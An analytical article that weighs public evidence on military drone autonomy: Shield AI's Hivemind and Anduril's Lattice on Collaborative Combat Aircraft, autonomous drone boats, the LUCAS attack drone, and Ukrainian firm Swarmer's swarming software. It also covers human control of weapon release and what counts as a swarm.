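Only the two jets were real, and the enemy aircraft were simulated. Shield AI calls them "constructive," which in military simulations usually means that a computer runs them, while a person in a simulator flies a "virtual" aircraft. The jets' sensors could not have detected simulated aircraft, so Hivemind must have received their positions as data. The test therefore covered planning and flying, but not finding enemy aircraft with radar or cameras.

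An earlier flight in August had checked the basic controls and behaviours on a BQM-177A. Before the December test, Naval Aviation News (2025) reported that the test would also assess how operators interact with several autonomous aircraft and direct them in real time. The Navy's account of the result contains no findings about operators, and neither the Navy's account nor the company's reports how often the jets kept the opponents out. A Navy project lead said the test was the first time her team had flown a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the sight of its remote-control operator. Her wording implies that such an operator was still assigned to the flight.

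The Navy hired Shield AI for the project in August 2024, so it had an interest in the project's success. But its account specifies what was simulated, which makes it more useful than most announcements. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Hivemind has since flown real Collaborative Combat Aircraft in formation.

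### A mixed team in Oklahoma

In 2026 Shield AI announced a flight that combined one V-BAT with several Hornets, faster drones suited to strikes, from the European company Destinus. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* is based on that announcement and does not specify the number of Hornets.

Before take-off, people loaded mission plans that set objectives for each aircraft, so at least the initial division of work was already complete. During the flight, Hivemind received updates, changed the flight paths and rearranged the formation. The article mentions no simulated enemy and no target.

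In this test, the V-BAT served as a radio relay between the ground station and the Hornets and did no reconnaissance. The relay kept updates coming when a direct link would have been unreliable, which is a sensible use of a drone that can stay up for a long time. The flight therefore tested teamwork with communications and gives little indication of what the Hornets would do without them. Defence Blog writes that the drones redistribute tasks among themselves in flight, but the two events it describes are a change of route and a change of formation, which the aircraft could make without exchanging any tasks.

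### Drone boats off Taiwan and Portsmouth

The boat tests come closer to an ordinary military task. TechRadar's *Hivemind AI takes command of drone boats*, published on 7 August 2026, describes a staged exercise off Pingtung in southern Taiwan with two models of boat, the SeaShark 600 and 800, made by the Taiwanese company Thunder Tiger. The boats searched with radar, cameras and the tracking signals that ships broadcast. After they found an object of interest, Hivemind organised the group's response, and the boats guided a vessel away from the area.

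Hivemind planned the boats' paths during the exercise instead of following set routes. TechRadar also writes that the software located the search zone on its own. This could mean that Hivemind steered the boats to a zone an operator had marked, or that it chose where to search, which would be a much larger decision to hand over. The article does not specify who set the zone or how many boats took part.

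The exercise used real boats on the water, but the companies arranged the encounter. Someone playing an intruder is likely to behave more predictably than a smuggler or a foreign coastguard. The published assessments of the result come from Shield AI and Thunder Tiger, which plan to continue working together.

The account of a similar demonstration in Portsmouth, England, is more complete. Seapower Magazine's *Shield AI and Kraken Technology Group demonstrate Hivemind-enabled autonomous maritime teaming* (2026), a company press release, describes two K3 Scout boats that searched a designated area, detected and classified a vessel, followed it and escorted it out. Hivemind then made a new plan and the boats resumed the search. Resuming the search matters because an operator with many vehicles saves little effort if each one waits for a new order after every interruption.

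The companies say Hivemind coordinated the search between the two boats, so software handled at least part of the task allocation. But dividing a search between two boats is simple enough that a person could do it by drawing a line down the middle of the map.

### LUCAS: the drone went to war before the software

SpektreWorks builds the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS), an American one-way attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed-136. It is about ten feet long and costs roughly $35,000, according to Breaking Defense's *Shield AI tapped to integrate autonomous software on LUCAS drone* (2026). Newdick puts its range at around half that of the Shahed, which can fly more than 1,000 miles.

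The US military launched a LUCAS drone from a warship in the Arabian Gulf in December 2025, and first used LUCAS in combat against Iran, in the campaign that began on 28 February 2026. The Aviationist (2026) reported that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, listed LUCAS among the systems it used in the first 48 hours. The military probably used a modest number, since the Pentagon's chief technology officer said in March that it had initially produced only dozens (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon selects Shield AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone*, 2026).

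Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the LUCAS drones used against Iran "indispensable", but they flew without Hivemind. Shield AI announced Hivemind's selection as the AI pilot for LUCAS only on 19 May, almost three months after the first strikes. The description of LUCAS as combat-proven therefore does not extend to Hivemind.

Shield AI (2026) said the Pentagon's research and engineering office had chosen it to bring AI-powered swarming to the LUCAS drone. A Pentagon official quoted in Defense Daily's *Shield AI’s AI Pilot Software Selected To Provide Collaborative Autonomy* was more cautious, saying the department had taken "the initial step to integrate and assess Hivemind on LUCAS". Shield AI would not tell DefenseScoop whether the work came under an existing contract. Newdick describes the company as one of several the Pentagon had shortlisted to provide AI pilots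 for the drone.

Under the plan, one operator would give a group of LUCAS drones its objectives and could change them during the flight. Hivemind would handle navigation and coordination, while a person would decide on strikes. That person needs a satellite link at the distances LUCAS can fly. Some of the drones already carry satellite terminals, and Newdick explains that a few of these could relay messages for a whole group. The rest would need to stay within radio range of one of these, and jamming could break either the radio or the satellite link.

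Brandon Tseng, Shield AI's president, argues that a cheap drone is no longer cheap if destroying a target takes 10 or 20 of them. At $35,000 each, they would cost $350,000 to $700,000 per target, and he wants one drone to be enough. This is a good argument for better accuracy, but terminal guidance could improve each drone's accuracy without any coordination. The case for a swarm is that drones can arrive together from different directions, avoid attacking the same target twice and replace losses. A demonstration would have to measure those things separately to show what coordination adds.

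Tseng said he wanted flight tests to begin in July, and that Shield AI had once put an AI pilot into a Ukrainian attack drone in only eight weeks. The company planned an operational demonstration for autumn 2026 in which one operator would command a swarm. Neither Shield AI nor the Pentagon appears to have published a result by early December.

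## Tasking uncrewed fighters in the US Air Force programme

Unlike LUCAS drones, the jets in the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme are reusable, and they carry air-to-air missiles. The Air Force plans to field about 1,000 of them, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026). Fielding is due to begin before the end of the decade, so the current evidence comes from tests.

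The first batch has two designs, Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A. The "Y" marks a prototype. The Air Force ordered production versions of both in June 2026 and is dropping the "Y", so the same aircraft appear in recent reports as the FQ-44A and FQ-42A.

### Software bought separately from the aircraft

Prus writes in *U.S. Air Force selects Anduril Lattice mission autonomy software* that mission autonomy software on these jets runs above what Anduril calls *flight autonomy*, which handles take-off, level flight, waypoints and landing. The aircraft's maker supplies the flight autonomy, but the Air Force can buy the mission software from another company.

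The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) defines how the two connect. A consortium that includes the Air Force developed this standard, and the government owns it. Mobility Engineering Technology reports that the consortium also created a development kit for companies that write mission autonomy software. According to Executive Gov, the Air Force has made the standard public so that companies can see how to connect their products.

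The division of labour largely determines what must cross the interface. If a pilot orders a jet to patrol a block of sky, the mission software needs the aircraft's position, remaining fuel and sensor detections. It then sends back commands for movements such as a turn or a climb, and the flight software works the engine and control surfaces to produce them. A related standard, the Universal Command and Control Interface, covers the orders themselves. The Air Force Research Laboratory describes it as a set of messages for "machine-to-machine, mission-level command and control".

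With a common interface, a request for a turn has the same form whichever company's program sends it, so one aircraft can run software from rival companies. Engineers can also update the mission software without changing the code that keeps the jet in the air, which makes frequent updates less dangerous.

The Air Force calls this approach "Mission Autonomy Sold Separately". Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* says that software can move between aircraft "in hours rather than months". An Air Force official named Dayton gave Military Embedded Systems a narrower example from laboratory work, in which replacing an operator's interface now takes under five hours instead of four months.

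Connecting new mission software to an aircraft for the first time takes much longer. In ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI*, Anduril says that connecting Hivemind to the jet's flight controls took several months of work with Shield AI's engineers, including many simulations. The arrangement also requires an aircraft maker to help a competitor succeed on its own jet. Both companies describe the cooperation as smooth, but they were announcing a success when they said so.

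### Three programs on two aircraft

The YFQ-42A was the first of the two jets to fly with separately supplied mission software. Military Times (2026) reported that in February 2026 it flew with Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software and carried out commands from a ground operator for more than four hours. The flight was a good test of whether data passes reliably between the operator, the software and the aircraft, but it is weaker evidence of tasking, because an aircraft can carry out commands without planning anything.

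The YFQ-44A followed on 24 February, using two programs in one flight. The jet took off over the Mojave Desert and flew itself to a set point, where Hivemind took over and worked through *test cards*, scripted instructions for each part of a test flight. Control then switched to Lattice for Mission Autonomy, Anduril's rival product, which completed the same test points before the jet landed.

The test cards included "mid-mission updates and initial operational behaviors", according to Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026). Updates are essential to tasking because without them an operator can only load a plan before takeoff. Anduril said the test points were representative of future missions, but neither company described them in detail.

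The switch shows that the interface works in the air as well as in simulation. Flying the same test points with both programs could also have allowed a direct comparison, but the companies published no scores. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice AIs* (2026) reports that Hivemind had already exchanged control with a government-owned program on General Atomics' MQ-20 Avenger, an older drone that stands in for a CCA in tests.

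### How Anduril lost the software contest and returned

Anduril won a contract in April 2024 to build CCA prototypes, but the Air Force held a separate competition for the mission software. In mid-2025 the company learned that the Air Force had not selected its software for the next stage of prototyping. Collins and Shield AI became the software suppliers.

Prus reports that, by Anduril's account, the company had simulators, flights on substitute aircraft and algorithms for formation flying and tactics by early 2025, but its testing was too slow. It also needed to explain better why the software took particular actions, and to make the aircraft behave in ways that felt natural to military pilots. These last two problems matter a great deal for tasking, because a pilot who assigns a task instead of steering has to predict what the software will do.

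Anduril rebuilt the product with its own money. It hired more engineers, former fighter pilots and weapons instructors, and expanded its simulations, which run faster than real time. It also built tools for planning, monitoring and reviewing missions, so that pilots could see why an aircraft had made a decision. The February flight was the rebuilt software's first on the YFQ-44A, and a more complex mission followed in March.

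In June 2026 the Air Force chose Anduril's software for the next phase. The contract pays for regular flights, including some that operational users will oversee directly. Anduril gave its account of the earlier defeat after winning, which makes it a neater recovery story than it would have been a year earlier, but the company had little reason to invent the defeat.

Shield AI announced its own award on 17 June. Although Shield AI (2026) calls it a production contract, the work consists of implementing behaviours for several aircraft operating together under human supervision. Anduril describes its own contract as a step "toward production-ready capability". The awards are good evidence that the Air Force trusts both suppliers enough to keep paying them, but not that either product is ready for a squadron.

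Because the Air Force contracts for software and aircraft separately, it could turn down Anduril's software without giving up Anduril's aircraft, and could later bring the software back without redesigning the jet.

### Orders from a laptop at Edwards

In April 2026 the Air Force let another group, its Experimental Operations Unit, direct the YFQ-44A in a series of sorties from Edwards Air Force Base in California. The unit develops ways of using the jets in combat. Its commander said each sortie had "a warfighter, not an engineer or test pilot" in control, according to TWZ's *YFQ-44 Fury Fighter Drone Wraps Contested Operations Test*.

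The operators worked from a ruggedised laptop, part of an Anduril command system called Menace-T. Anduril says they used it to load mission plans, start the automatic taxi and take-off, task the aircraft in flight and handle the data afterwards. The aircraft flew itself, so the operators didn't need the sticks and video feed of a remote cockpit.

Neither TWZ nor the Air Force gives an example of an order the operators sent in flight, so "task the aircraft" could mean telling it to patrol an area and letting software choose the route, or sending it new waypoints. The operators also loaded plans before take-off, so the exercise is better evidence that ordinary airmen can operate the jet than that they can give it open-ended tasks.

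The Air Force was mainly interested in logistics. The sorties refined procedures for deploying and sustaining the aircraft, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026), and the operators worked as if from a small forward base. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* reported that Anduril said maintaining the jet took only "a handful" of people with a few days of training. However, the caption of an official photograph describes Anduril technicians working on the aircraft alongside the airmen. The exercise therefore does not establish how many people a squadron would need without the manufacturer's help.

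The YFQ-42A, which had recently had an accident on take-off, did not take part. TWZ asked the base whether the aircraft had been due to join.

### The missile shot of July 2026

In July a YFQ-44A became the first American CCA to fire a live air-to-air missile, an AIM-120, which is built to hit aircraft well beyond visual range. The jet fired the missile from under its wing at a "digital target" that existed only as data.

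*YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes Anduril's description of the test. The jet took off from Edwards, Lattice received a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft to engage the target, and the jet fired as instructed.

| Part | In the July test |
|---|---|
| Transit | The jet flew out from Edwards |
| Search | Not tested, because the track arrived as data |
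| Task allocation | Not tested with a single jet |
| Target selection | The operator told the jet what to engage |
| Strike approval | The operator |
| Final approach | The missile flew, but had no physical target to hit |

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon remains "exclusively with a human operator". The Air Force did not name the operator who authorised the shot or say where that person was. The operator was probably on the ground, because no fighter pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight until October.

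In the same statement, General Dale White, who manages the programme, said the aircraft could "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two descriptions are compatible if a person approves the attack and sets its limits, and software then manoeuvres the aircraft into position and releases the missile. In that case, the software may choose when to fire. A delay of a few seconds between approval and release hardly matters against a digital target, but in a real battle a friendly aircraft could cross the missile's path in that time.

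Other countries had already run more demanding target tests. Trevithick recalls that in December 2025 a Turkish Kizilelma drone fired a missile at a flying target drone and an Australian MQ-28 hit one with an AIM-120. The American test was more useful for checking the chain of orders and the safe release of the weapon than for showing that the jet could shoot something down.

### Orders from a fighter cockpit

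The Air Force wants fighter pilots to eventually give these orders while flying their own aircraft. It began with the MQ-20, which an F-22 pilot directed with a tablet over Nevada on 21 October 2025, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025).

The tablet works with the F-22's existing mission systems. Australian Aviation's *US Air Force demonstrates manned-unmanned teaming capabilities* describes it as a plug-and-play control system that engineers can adapt to other aircraft, and reports that the pilot used it to direct the MQ-20 through a mission profile. A new computing module in the F-22 runs the added software, while data links and radios from the defence company L3Harris carry messages between the two aircraft. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* quotes a statement that the module and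 tablet are parts of an "end-to-end" communications system.

A second F-22 and MQ-20 flight, in February 2026, covered several kinds of order. Bolt Flight's *U.S. Air Force Demonstrates F-22 and MQ-20 Avenger Manned-Unmanned Teaming* lists waypoints, a combat air patrol and an engagement with an airborne threat. They differ greatly in how much the software must decide. Flying to waypoints needs only an autopilot. On a combat air patrol, an aircraft guards an area of sky, so the software has to choose a path and revise it as the situation changes. In an engagement, it also has to account for an opponent's position and movements in every choice.

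Crewed fighters flew beside both CCA designs in the summer of 2026 without controlling them. In early October, an F-22 pilot became the first to command a real CCA from a fighter, sending "high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A", in the Air Force's words. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, reports that the drone's software carried out the directives as manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The Air Force plans to pair its CCAs only with F-22s at first, but is considering the F-35A and versions of the F-15 and F-16.

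This is stronger evidence of tasking than the April exercise because, in the official account, the pilot gave broad orders and the software flew the aircraft to carry them out. It is still unclear how broad the orders were. "Attack from the north" and "keep enemy fighters away from this area" are both high-level directives, but the second leaves far more for the software to decide.

### Two jets under Hivemind

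The next step was to fly CCAs together. On 26 October 2026, Hivemind flew two YFQ-44As in coordinated air-combat manoeuvres over the Nevada test range, according to the Greek journalist Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026) in *FQ-44A Fury*. The news came out two weeks later. Comoglio (2026), in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*, attributes it to Shield AI.

Formation flying requires each aircraft to keep adjusting to the other's movements. Stassis adds that the jets used tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range. In such a fight, the two jets might spread out so that one tracks the enemy while the other prepares to fire, and the software has to coordinate the timing of their movements.

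This was fairly new to the programme. As recently as September, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described combat beyond visual range as the next step for AI-flown aircraft, which already routinely fought mock dogfights at close range. DARPA is the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

The flight supports Shield AI's claim that Hivemind can coordinate two real CCAs. It is less useful to a commander deciding whether to send those jets against an enemy, because carrying out a tactic is easier than winning with it. Two jets can fly a pincer movement perfectly with no opponent present, and a company can fairly report that as a success.

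### Jamming, several jets and a live opponent

The Air Force promises that a person will decide on every weapon release, which requires a working radio link. If an enemy jams the link, nobody can approve a shot, so under that promise the jet has to hold fire however good its software is. The Air Force also says an operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times", but no one can guarantee that against a capable jammer.

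The April exercise did not settle this, although the Air Force described its setting as a "contested environment". The base's preparations for the flights included coordinating radio frequencies so that users would not interfere with one another. This is sensible at a busy test centre, but it makes radio conditions easier than they would be against an enemy. A more demanding test would cut the link after a jet had accepted a task, then record whether the jet continued, waited or flew home, and whether the operator had expected this.

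In one of the October flights, a fighter pilot directed a single CCA, and in the other, two CCAs manoeuvred together under Hivemind. Neither tested a pilot directing several CCAs, who would have to follow what each was doing while flying a single-seat fighter and watching for threats. Lockheed Martin (2025), which builds the F-22, praised the "simple and intuitive interfaces" of the first MQ-20 flight, but the pilot's workload was fairly light, with one drone and a planned mission profile. Measuring how long pilots take to give an order, and how many threats they miss while doing so, would be better evidence of the interface's quality than its maker's description.

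An opponent who is trying to win would test both the software and the pilot's trust in it. The July missile had only a digital target, the combat tasks in the F-22 demonstration were simulated, and the target drones in the Turkish and Australian tests did not shoot back. A human pilot flying against the CCAs could fake a retreat, use a jammer to hide or attack the F-22 directing them. The Air Force could see whether the CCAs changed their plan sensibly or continued a task that no longer made sense.

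## What counts as a swarm, tested on Swarmer's software

Companies and journalists use "swarm" for almost any group of drones, from two boats sharing a search to hundreds of attack drones crossing a border on the same night. In a stricter sense, a swarm is a group of vehicles that exchange information and divide work among themselves. This definition sets no minimum size. A good way to apply it is to ask what the other drones would do about the unfinished work of one that crashed halfway through the mission.

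### Salvos, separate routes and formations

Russia often launches hundreds of Shahed one-way attack drones at Ukraine at once. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) classes these attacks as large salvos, because each drone generally follows a route assigned before launch. There is no public evidence that the remaining Shaheds reassign targets when air defences destroy some of them. Some of the decoys that fly with them may relay messages, but drones linked by radio are a swarm only if they change what they do in response to the messages.

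Drones on separate routes can look much better coordinated because a planner chooses the routes and timings so that they arrive together. Each drone then follows its own plan without contacting the rest. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb on 1 June 2025, 117 FPV drones attacked air bases deep inside Russia after 18 months of preparation. Militarnyi credits the result to the planning, not to collective behaviour by the drones. Multi-drone control, as Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes it, also belongs in this category, since one system calculates all the routes and a pilot takes over at the end.

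Drones in a formation exchange data because each one needs its neighbours' positions to keep the right distance. The group can also change shape in flight, as the Hivemind drones did in Oklahoma. If one crashes, the others may close the gap, but none of them takes over its job. In a swarm, another drone takes over that job, or the group divides the remaining work again.

Swarmer's own definition is narrower. Kupriienko told Kryzhanivska that every member of a swarm has complete information about all the others and can make decisions independently, with no leader and no single point of failure. In an earlier interview, Mind.ua's *Lords of the Swarm*, he emphasised that a swarm, unlike a simple group of drones, keeps analysing its tasks and changes the mission when new information arrives.

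Telling every drone everything about all the others puts a heavy load on the radios. If each drone sends its data separately to every other, three drones need six one-way streams, eight need 56 and 25 need 600. Broadcasting reduces the number of transmissions, but each drone still has to receive data from all the rest while an enemy tries to jam the signal. According to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, Swarmer's drones overloaded their networks early on by sending one another too much information. In April 2026 the company announced a partnership with HIMERA, a Ukrainian maker of jam-resistant radios.

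### An attack on a trench

The best-known account of Swarmer's software in combat is The Wall Street Journal's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* (2 September 2025). In an extract on Slashdot, a senior Ukrainian officer describes a common operation that uses one reconnaissance drone and two drones carrying small bombs against a Russian trench.

The operator gives the drones a zone to search for an enemy position and a command to engage when they spot it. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers. Software on the drones then determines which bomber will release its bombs and when. The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations* says the operator authorises the attack after the drones identify a target, though the officer's description would also fit a command given in advance.

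The officer said his unit had used the software more than 100 times, typically with three drones, and that other units had flown as many as eight together. Kupriienko said Swarmer had tested it with up to 25 drones. Ukrainian forces had first used the software about a year earlier, to lay mines.

The officer is a reliable source on the procedure because his unit carries it out. The claim that the drones adapt when one has a low battery comes from the company (Cherevko, 2025, *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*). Neither man gave a hit rate or compared the results with those of three pilots attacking the same trench.

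Kryzhanivska noticed at the time that some specialist outlets described the technology as still in testing and others as in regular use. Both descriptions are understandable, because a hundred operations in a year is about two a week, which is regular use for one unit but very little in a war that uses up millions of drones.

Swarmer's president, Alex Fink, gave investors a more detailed history in May 2026, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Swarmer Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026). In many early missions, software flew the drones to the target area and back, but a pilot took control for the shot. Later, reconnaissance drones sent video to an operator, who marked targets on the screen, and software rather than the operator chose which attack drone would take which target. Fink said most missions now work this way. Groups had grown from three drones to between eight and ten.

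In Fink's version, a person picks out each target, whereas in the officer's version the operator only sets a zone to search. But the software in Fink's version has more to allocate, because it must divide six drones among four marked targets. When two bombers attack one trench, it only has to set the order and timing.

### Three drones and three observation points

Swarmer has not published its algorithm for making such plans, but the general problem is old in mathematics. A small invented example shows how software can solve it.

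Three drones have to watch three points. The table gives each drone's flying distance to each point. The last column gives the longest outward flight that leaves the drone enough battery to watch the point for a while and return.

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Battery limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 km | 3 km | 7 km | 10 km |
| Drone B | 3 km | 6 km | 9 km | 10 km |
| Drone C | 5 km | 4 km | 6 km | 5 km |

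The software has to cover all three points with the least total flying, without sending any drone beyond its limit. There are six ways to match the drones to the points.

| Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Total distance | Within battery limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | 2 + 6 + 6 = 14 km | No |
| A | C | B | 2 + 4 + 9 = 15 km | Yes |
| B | A | C | 3 + 3 + 6 = 12 km | No |
| **B** | **C** | **A** | **3 + 4 + 7 = 14 km** | **Yes** |
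| C | A | B | 5 + 3 + 9 = 17 km | Yes |
| C | B | A | 5 + 6 + 7 = 18 km | Yes |

The shortest plan, at 12 kilometres, would not work because drone C cannot reach point 3. The best workable plan covers 14 kilometres and sends drone A to point 3, even though A is closest to point 1. If each drone in turn took the nearest free point, A would go to point 1 and B to point 2, leaving C with point 3.

Now drone B fails just after take-off, before the distances have changed much. Two drones cannot watch three points, so the software needs a rule for choosing which point to leave unwatched. If the rule is to cover any two points with the least flying, A goes to point 1 and C to point 2, for a total of 6 kilometres. No drone watches point 3, the most remote, which might be where the enemy is expected.

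If, however, the operator has marked points 1 and 3 as the most important, A continues to point 3, because C cannot get there. C switches from point 2 to point 1, although nothing has gone wrong with it. The software can make this change in flight only because a person ranked the points beforehand.

Checking every plan soon becomes impossible as the number of drones grows. Eight drones can be assigned to eight points in 40,320 ways, and for 25 of each the number of plans has 26 digits. The *Hungarian method*, which mathematicians developed in the 1950s, finds the best plan without trying them all. A cheap computer can use it to assign 25 drones almost instantly.

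Keeping the table correct is harder. In a group with no leader, each drone can run the same calculation and reach the same plan, provided they all have the same data. If drone A misses the message about C's weak battery, it will choose the 12-kilometre plan and fly to point 2. C has the correct figure, so it will also fly to point 2. No drone then watches point 3, even though both drones calculated correctly.

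An attack can use the same method with targets in place of observation points. Fink told investors that Swarmer's software gives a target to the drone with the highest probability of hitting it, so those probabilities would replace the distances in the table. Kupriienko says in Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* that the drones can also exchange targets, choose a suitable payload and check the damage afterwards. Each of these abilities adds information to the table. For example, a drone with a small bomb has a poor chance against a tank however close it is.

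Swarmer describes its method only in outline. Kupriienko told Mind.ua that a trained model makes decisions within limits set by conventional programming. This should make the drones more predictable for their users. For the first combat version, the company cut many functions, restricted the software to one type of drone and added a "big red button" that could bring a drone home.

Restricting it to one type of drone made sense because drones that differ in speed, range and payload are much harder to compare in a single plan. Kryzhanivska identified mixing them as the main challenge for Ukrainian swarm developers in 2025.

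### Swarmer after its stock-market listing

Swarmer has had to disclose more about its business since it listed on the Nasdaq on 17 March 2026. In May, Meta Bureau, a drone maker in Kyiv, agreed to pay $2.86 million for Swarmer's software. An analyst on the investor call put the deal at 16,000 licences.

Only some of those drones get the full autonomy software. The rest get Swarmer OS, a basic operating system that handles encryption, messages between drones and video streaming. Fink said it "does not include any autonomy". Meta Bureau can upgrade the basic drones later for up to $10.4 million, more than three times the price of the original order, so most of the drones probably start with the basic version. The number of drones carrying Swarmer's software is therefore a poor guide to how many can join a swarm.

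Swarmer's revenue is not evidence of a rapid spread either. Revenue was $20,325 in the first quarter. It rose to $216,413 in the second, when the company lost $7.3 million, according to Quartr's *Swarmer (SWMR) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Swarmer says it typically records licence revenue when customers activate the software, which can be long after they sign a contract. Units may also still be flying drones with older licences. But the company expects no further revenue from its historically largest customer in Ukraine, and says some types of drone it used to supply have become less relevant.

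Swarmer has moved towards smaller and cheaper drones. The earlier missions mostly used larger ones. In spring 2026 Kupriienko told Kryzhanivska that Swarmer had spent six or seven months preparing its software for operational use on FPV drones, starting with groups of ten or more. Swarmer also demonstrated a "seek-and-hit" operation in Japan with eight-inch drones, but Fink did not tell investors how many flew or how they shared the work.

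Kupriienko has said that one Swarmer swarm can include up to 690 drones. Earlier, in September 2025, Kryzhanivska reported 690 as the number of units that could connect to the system at the same time. That is a limit on connections, and it doesn't show that 690 drones have flown together. Swarmer announced plans in 2025 to test more than 100 drones, but the highest figure in Militarnyi's August 2026 discussion of its swarm sizes was still 25.

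Swarmer also wants to add ground robots. In September it agreed to buy the Ukrainian manufacturer Ratel Robotics for up to $224 million in cash and shares, according to secwatch.observer's *Swarmer to acquire Ratel Robotics for up to $224M* (2026). The purchase was still pending in November, when Swarmer (2026) said it intended to sell complete systems as well as software. Owning a manufacturer would make it easier to fit the software to the robots, but it would not by itself solve ground navigation, which Kupriienko called a major challenge two years after Swarmer first put its system on ground vehicles.

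### Are three drones a swarm?

The argument for calling the three drones at the trench a swarm rests on four premises:

1. A swarm depends on how its members share the work, whatever their number.
2. These drones exchange information in flight.
3. They use it to divide the work without asking the operator.
4. The group can continue if it loses a member.

Sceptics reject the swarm label for Swarmer's software because of the number of drones involved. The Decoder cites military experts who say a full-scale swarm means hundreds of drones acting together, and SAN reports a similar view among researchers. Kupriienko's definition doesn't mention a number, and Militarnyi also treats autonomy as key.

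The sceptics are right that size matters in battle. Much of the military interest in swarms comes from the hope of sending more drones than a defence can stop, and three drones will not do that. But size is a better guide to what a swarm can achieve than to whether a group counts as one. If size defined a swarm, a Russian salvo would be more of a swarm than Swarmer's drones, even though its members do not share any work.

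The premise that Swarmer's drones exchange information is the least controversial. Swarmer's trouble with overloaded networks supports it, since drones that did not communicate could not have had that problem, and a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing fault.

The software had fairly little work to divide at the trench. The operator chooses the types and number of drones before the mission, so the roles of one scout and two bombers were already fixed. That left the software to choose between two orders of attack and set the timing. A sceptic could reasonably compare this to a traffic light, which also decides who goes first and when.

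Swarmer has a better case for calling its software a swarm in the later kind of mission that Fink described, where the software matches several attack drones to several targets. This is task allocation in the full sense, but the evidence for it is weaker because it comes from an executive speaking to investors, while the account of the trench attack comes from a serving officer. Tollast, the RUSI analyst, gave the company some credit in 2025, saying that even limited coordination among several drones was meaningful progress.

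**Surviving a loss.** This is the hardest test for the three drones. By Swarmer's own definition, as Kupriienko gives it, a swarm must not have a single point of failure. If one bomber fails, the other can attack. But if the only reconnaissance drone crashes before it finds the trench, the bombers have no route to follow unless they can search for themselves, and the officer's account does not mention that they can. If they can't, the reconnaissance drone is a single point of failure. A group of eight with two reconnaissance drones could avoid the problem.

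Kryzhanivska reports Kupriienko's claim that the other drones adjust at once. An account of a real mission in which this happened, especially one that lost its scout, would make the claim much more convincing.

The trio therefore qualifies as a swarm in the ordinary strict sense, because the drones share information and decide part of the work among themselves, but it probably fails Swarmer's narrower test. SAN quotes Zak Kallenborn, a drone-warfare expert at King's College London, saying that until now swarms had been "more prophecy than reality", which suggests he sees these attacks as a real change.

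A commander would still be wrong to expect drones running Swarmer's software to coordinate in large numbers, as people usually expect of a swarm. Russia can send hundreds of drones that do not coordinate, while Ukraine can coordinate a handful. Militarnyi argues that swarms will matter strategically only when one side can combine numbers with coordination, and that neither side has done so at scale.

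## One pilot taking over several drones in turn

One operator can run several drones without a swarm. In *group control*, the drones fly planned routes by themselves, and a pilot takes over each one for the last few minutes, so the drones don't need to divide any work among themselves. Ukrainian units already use this method, while some are still waiting for swarms. Volodymyr "Colt", an officer of the 412th Nemesis brigade, said of swarms that "the only question is when it will happen" (AFP, carried by Malay Mail, 2026).

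### From the map to the drop

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence calls its version "multi-drone control" and is working with Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-innovation cluster, to spread it. The operator marks an area, and software plans routes that avoid collisions. The drones then take off one after another and fly there without GPS. The operator follows them all on one interface, switches between them with one click and steers each by hand for the final minutes.

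The ministry does not explain how the software keeps the drones apart. The drones take off one after another, which leaves a gap between them, and the software could also give each one its own altitude. The ministry's picture of the interface shows altitude and voltage readings beside the routes. Voltage indicates the remaining battery charge, which helps an operator decide which drone to take over first if two arrive together.

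According to the ministry, the drones keep their orientation under jamming "thanks to secure communications", which suggests that they navigate partly by radio. The ministry's claim that they are invulnerable to electronic warfare is too strong, because a powerful or close enough jammer can still break a jam-resistant link, and the operator needs a link to take over at the end.

The pilot flies the last part because small errors matter most there. A drone can be 50 metres off course for most of the flight without harm, but soldiers under fire may be unable to fetch a box of ammunition that lands 50 metres from their trench.

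### Twice as many deliveries

As evidence that the system works, the ministry says the "Da Vinci Wolves" battalion doubled its deliveries in a month. InternetUA's *Групове керування дронами* (2026) repeats the figure from a Facebook post by a regional recruitment office. The office also says the system reduces the load on operators, but gives no measurement of that load. Its post came out four days after the ministry's announcement, so it is probably not independent evidence.

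The ministry does not report the starting number, group sizes, cargo weights, drone losses or number of pilots. A battalion could double its deliveries by giving each pilot two drones instead of one, or by getting twice as many drones and pilots and flying every mission by hand. Deliveries per hour of pilot time would distinguish the two cases. Weight also matters, because ten loads of 15 kilograms bring a position more supplies than twenty loads of five.

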